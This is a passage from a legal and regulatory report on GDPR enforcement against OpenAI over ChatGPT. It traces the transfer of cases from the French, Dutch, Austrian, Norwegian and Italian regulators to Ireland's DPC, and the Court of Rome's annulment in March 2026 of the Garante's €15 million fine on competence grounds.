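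The Austrian privacy group noyb asked Austria's regulator not to apply the one-stop-shop to its complaint against OpenAI. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* does not give the reasons for the request. The regulator concluded in September 2024 that the case was not for Austria alone to handle.

### The ten months the CNIL had

The CNIL could therefore decide the complaints alone for just over ten months, from 13 April 2023, when it opened its procedure, until 15 February 2024. It had reason to expect this power to end, because OpenAI had opened its Dublin office during 2023, according to CPO Magazine.

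Waiting for the taskforce would have used up all of this time. Global Relay mentions reports that several national authorities were waiting for it. If the CNIL was one of them, it received the common analysis too late to use in a decision of its own, because the taskforce's report came out 14 weeks after Ireland took over.

The CNIL may also have lacked the means to inspect a large language model. In the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), its president, Marie-Laure Denis, listed designing a method and tools for checking AI systems among the tasks for 2025 to 2028. A lack of tools would explain a slow inquiry into how OpenAI trained its models. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a ruling on a wrong date of birth, which anyone could check by asking ChatGPT.

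The CNIL kept a limited role after the transfer. Under Opinion 8/2019, the steps an authority has already taken remain valid, and the new lead authority can use the evidence. The DPC must also send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the CNIL objects and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB can settle the matter with a binding decision, as it did with Meta. The CNIL therefore has a formal say that it lacked in the taskforce, but only if the DPC drafts a decision.

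### What happened to the French complaints?

It is not clear what happened to the French complaints. The last firm public record is from June 2023, when Vallet listed the procedure as still under way. The chronology of 2024 in the CNIL's annual report lists no transfer, closure or decision, but it covers only highlights and might omit one. The complainants may know more, since a regulator has to tell them the outcome.

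The file should probably have gone to Dublin under Opinion 8/2019. But the opinion is mainly about infringements that continue over time, so a national authority could argue that it can keep a case about conduct that has ended. In May 2024, three months after the change, the EDPB was still referring to the national authorities' ongoing investigations. The Garante kept its own case, and a court in Rome later had to consider how the opinion applied to that case.

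A Dutch case best shows what a transfer would have meant. In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for the personal data it held on them, including any it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the answer, they complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023, before OpenAI had its Irish establishment. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland on 2 April 2024, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The French complaints also predated the Irish establishment and were made six months before the Dutch one.

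The DPC took nearly six months to write to OpenAI, which then replied to the complainant within three weeks. OpenAI sent a copy of the complainant's data and explained how it trained its models. The complainant was still dissatisfied and raised the right to object to training. In November 2024 OpenAI answered that its training data, unlike a search engine, had no index of people. The company said it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of a person. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

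The DPC asked the complainant to reply by a set date if they were still unhappy. It heard nothing, treated the dispute as settled, and closed the case in May 2025, 19 months after the complaint. Under Irish law, a complaint settled this way counts as withdrawn. The complainant got their data and a promise about the future, but the DPC did not rule on whether OpenAI's first answer had been lawful. Libeau had wanted operators to be able to find every occurrence of a name in the training data, and OpenAI told the Dutch complainant it could not do this.

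The Austrian complaint is closer to Bothorel's, because it concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to DailyAI, OpenAI said that it could not fix the error and that people should ask for erasure instead. noyb filed the complaint on 29 April 2024. The Austrian regulator tried conciliation first, and OpenAI sent the person a reply that noyb considered incomplete. The complaint reached the DPC's complaint-handling unit only on 20 January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending late that year.

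In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, about a far more serious falsehood. ChatGPT had stated that a user had murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. The DPC had taken over this case by the end of June, and in early 2026 noyb listed it as pending too.

Some of the delay comes from passing cases between countries. The CNIL's secretary general and his deputy wrote in the 2024 annual report that differences between national procedures may have held back cooperation, and that a planned EU regulation should give complainants a stronger role.

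If the French complaints did go to Dublin, the DPC could try to settle them too. It considers settlement particularly suitable for complaints from individual consumers who could not get a company to respect their rights. Vilain's complaint about the sign-up process would be easy to settle if OpenAI now shows its terms to new users in France. Bothorel's would be harder, since OpenAI would have to correct the answer or persuade him that blocking it was enough. If he disagreed with how the DPC had handled a settlement, he could ask the Irish High Court to review it.

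## What became of Italy's case against OpenAI?

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned to Italy and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A judge in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. She held that Ireland's DPC had become responsible for the case before the Garante decided it, and she did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

### From the notice to the fine

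On 26 January 2024, nine months after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante sent OpenAI a formal notice of alleged violations. The notice concerned the service as it was on 30 March 2023, the day of the emergency order, so later improvements could reduce a fine but not cancel a violation. On 15 February, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. OpenAI replied to the Garante in writing on 11 March and attended a hearing on 11 April.

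OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply to ChatGPT when it launched on 30 November 2022. It said it had released a free research preview, and that the law began to apply only once people in the EU discovered the preview and used it as a service. The Garante answered that the test is whether a company intends to offer a service, not whether the public discovers it. People in the EU could use ChatGPT from the first day, and six weeks later OpenAI and its outside lawyers were already working on a data protection assessment.

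OpenAI also pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and notices it had published since 2016, some of which explained that it trained its models on public web data. The Garante saw no reason for ordinary people to look there for this information, especially if they had never used ChatGPT. It added that OpenAI's claim to have informed the general public through specialist papers was hard to reconcile with its claim that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised it.

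In decision no. 755 of 2 November 2024, the Garante found five violations. It announced the decision in a press release on 20 December (Garante privacy, 2024). The resulting fine was the first under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

| Violation found by the Garante | GDPR articles | Date it was complete | Fine |
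|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notify the Garante of the March leak | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it started | 5(2), 6 | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| Did not properly inform users and non-users about training | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
| Did not check users' ages | 24, 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | Part of the same €9 million |
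| Did not carry out the information campaign as ordered in April 2023 | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

The leak that started the case accounted for only 2% of the fine. The Garante considered the leak minor because it affected few people in Italy and OpenAI fixed it quickly. More than a third of the fine was for the information campaign, which OpenAI had run without the Garante's agreement. OpenAI called this a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time.

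The Garante took the three violations behind the €9 million much more seriously. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and its training data could include information about almost anyone in the country who had a trace online. The Garante dropped a further charge about children's consent under Article 8, because OpenAI relied on a contract with its users rather than on consent. But OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission for users aged 13 to 17, and without age checks OpenAI could not show that its contracts with those users were valid.

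The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of roughly €948 million. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, questioned whether the amount was proportionate in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). He noted that it was not far below the €20 million fine on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. He nevertheless thought the findings were hard to contest.

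The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI would have to explain how it collected people's data for training and how people could object or have their data erased. This time the Garante had to approve the content first.

### What the Garante kept and what it sent to Ireland

By November 2024 the Garante had accepted that the DPC was OpenAI's lead authority. But it argued that the transfer rule in the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019 applied only to ongoing infringements. It therefore kept the five violations in the table, all of which it considered finished before 15 February 2024, and sent the DPC the issues it considered ongoing.

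The Garante therefore split the question of legal basis in two. It treated OpenAI's failure to identify a legal basis in advance as complete on launch day. Whether legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI settled on, could justify the training was a continuing question, which went to Ireland's data regulator.

The Garante also referred the issue of accuracy to Ireland's data regulator. It wrote that the problem of false output was far from solved and that OpenAI was still changing its models and safeguards. Inaccuracy had been one of the four grounds for the emergency order of March 2023, but the Garante never made a final ruling on it. The Italian decision would therefore not have resolved the issue of false statements, which Bothorel and Libeau had raised with the CNIL, even if it had stood.

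The Garante gave two different dates for the end of the violations. Its findings treated the three violations behind the €9 million as complete on 30 November 2022, but its calculation of the fine described them as lasting until 30 March 2023, when its emergency order ended them. Both dates fall well before the DPC's recognition of the Irish establishment, but the discrepancy shows that it can be hard to say when such an infringement ended.

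### The judgment of 18 March 2026

OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. Instead it challenged the decision in court on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the campaign. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full €15 million.

Judge Damiana Colla annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, in judgment no. 4153/2026 of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome. She ruled only on competence, the legal power to decide the case, and her reasoning went as follows:

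1. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that sets up in the EU while a case is open, so Opinion 8/2019 fills the gap. It is not binding law, but courts and regulators should treat it as an authoritative guide so that the GDPR works the same way across the EU.
2. Under the opinion, only a final decision fixes competence for good.
3. The Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024, but it had not reached a final decision when the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland on 15 February. It should have transferred the whole case immediately.

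The Garante's distinction between finished and continuing infringements depended on paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the questions before it were "mainly" about continuing or continuous infringements. In decision no. 755, the Garante had applied the opinion "exclusively" to such infringements. Colla pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "exclusively". She thought the EDPB was describing which cases come up most often, since a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement than a short one.

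She also had practical objections. A court should settle which authority is competent before it looks at the merits, but under the Garante's approach it would first have to examine each infringement to see whether it was over. Several authorities could also end up handling parts of the same case, as happened here. The Garante's uncertainty about the dates gives these objections some weight.

The Garante had also argued that the rules in force when the infringements took place should determine competence. Colla replied that the facts had changed, not the rules, because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland.

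She took it as confirmation that several other regulators had opened proceedings against OpenAI over the same conduct and later sent their files to the DPC. She did not name them, so it is unclear whether the CNIL was among them. But not every regulator seems to have read the rule her way. Christakis recalls in the Cross-Border Data Forum that, shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another EU regulator told him its own decision on OpenAI was ready and about to be published. By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

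Christakis also quotes a footnote, which Colla did not discuss, from the EDPB's taskforce report of May 2024 that favours the Garante. Writing about OpenAI specifically, the EDPB said that national authorities should hand their open cases to the lead authority if the infringement was "continuing or continuous". It would have had little reason to add this qualification if every pending case had to move. The footnote does not settle the matter, because the EDPB did not say that cases about finished infringements should stay where they were.

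Colla's use of Italian case law is less convincing. She cited two rulings of the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court, in which the Garante could act because there was a company or an establishment in Italy. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) describes her judgment as consistent with that case law. But if the Garante always needed an establishment in Italy, it could not have acted against OpenAI in 2023 either, and Colla accepted that it had opened its proceedings lawfully.

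### What the court did not decide

Colla did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, which included whether the GDPR applied from launch day, whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, and whether the fine was too high. She made each side bear its own costs because the questions were new and she had not ruled on the merits. OpenAI no longer has a fine to pay, but it cannot cite the judgment as proof that it complied with the GDPR. Days before the judgment, a court in Luxembourg had annulled a €746 million GDPR fine against Amazon but largely upheld the regulator's findings, whereas no findings remain in force in the OpenAI case.

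Colla also did not rule on the suspension of March 2023, because OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision. Her reasoning suggests that the Garante was competent to order the suspension, since OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. She also mentioned the exception for urgent measures in Article 66, but it could not justify a fine imposed 20 months after the leak.

Canada had no equivalent rule for moving a case to another country's regulator. Its privacy authorities also began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in 2023 and reached findings on the merits in May 2026.

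### Can anyone still punish OpenAI for the launch?

Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga think that perhaps no regulator can now act on OpenAI's conduct at launch. *Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) argues that the judge explained how the Garante lost competence but not how the DPC gained it. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no Irish establishment at launch. The Garante may be unable to act because OpenAI has since set one up, and the DPC may be unable to act because the conduct came before it.

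They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen European authorities. If it opened an office in one EU country, and that country's regulator recognised the office a month before another authority was due to issue a fine, then under the Rome judgment that fine and any other pending one would be invalid. The new lead authority might then be unable to punish any violation that had ended before the office existed.

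The firm ADVANT Nctm, by contrast, reads the judgment as meaning that the case "merely changes hands". It says the DPC will presumably deal with the alleged violations in cooperation with the other authorities.

The dates support Christakis and Monga most clearly on the leak. OpenAI should have notified the Garante by 23 March 2023. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary the next day. The DPC recognised the subsidiary almost 11 months later. So the violation was complete before the Irish company existed. It would also be strange for the DPC to punish OpenAI for not notifying the Garante, since the DPC was the one regulator OpenAI had told about the leak.

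The information campaign raises a similar problem. Its deadline was 15 May 2023, after OpenAI had founded the subsidiary but nine months before the DPC recognised it. The DPC would have to punish OpenAI for disobeying another regulator's order to advertise in the Italian media.

The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing also supports Christakis and Monga's argument. The definition, which the Tribunale di Roma quotes in its judgment, requires the processing to take place in the context of the activities of one or more establishments in the EU. OpenAI had none in November 2022, so it is doubtful that its processing at launch was cross-border in this sense. If it was not, the one-stop-shop rule did not cover it. Colla did not apply the definition to the launch period.

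Their argument is weaker for problems that continued. The DPC can examine whether legitimate interests justify OpenAI's training today, and whether OpenAI handles false statements well enough. OpenAI introduced its 2023 age checks only in Italy, so if users in France could still sign up without an age check after 15 February 2024, the DPC could examine that too. The possible gap is therefore limited to penalties for what OpenAI did, or failed to do, in the first few months.

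Colla seems right about the opinion's wording, because "mainly" does not mean "exclusively". The EDPB also chose its rule partly to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself competent, which suggests it expected the new lead authority to be able to decide any case it received. But an EDPB opinion cannot give the DPC a power that the GDPR does not, and Christakis and Monga have the better argument about what the GDPR allows. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

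Until it does, companies from outside the EU have a reason to time when they open an office there. PPC Land describes how a company could launch without an EU office, accept any early orders, and then open one in the member state of its choice before a regulator reaches a final decision. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this. It told the Garante that it had started work on its Irish subsidiary before the leak.

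### Did the Garante appeal?

There is no public record of an appeal. When the judgment came out in March 2026, the Garante said it had not yet seen the reasoning and could not yet decide whether to challenge the judgment. The full reasoning became public on 28 May, and in June PPC Land still described an appeal to the Corte di Cassazione as possible. The case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) ends with the judgment.

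The Garante's press summary of 2 July 2026, *Relazione sull’attività 2025*, does not mention the judgment or an appeal, but this proves little because the summary was about the regulator's work in 2025. On its website, the Garante describes decision no. 755 as "temporarily removed" because of the judgment, which leaves open whether the decision will return.
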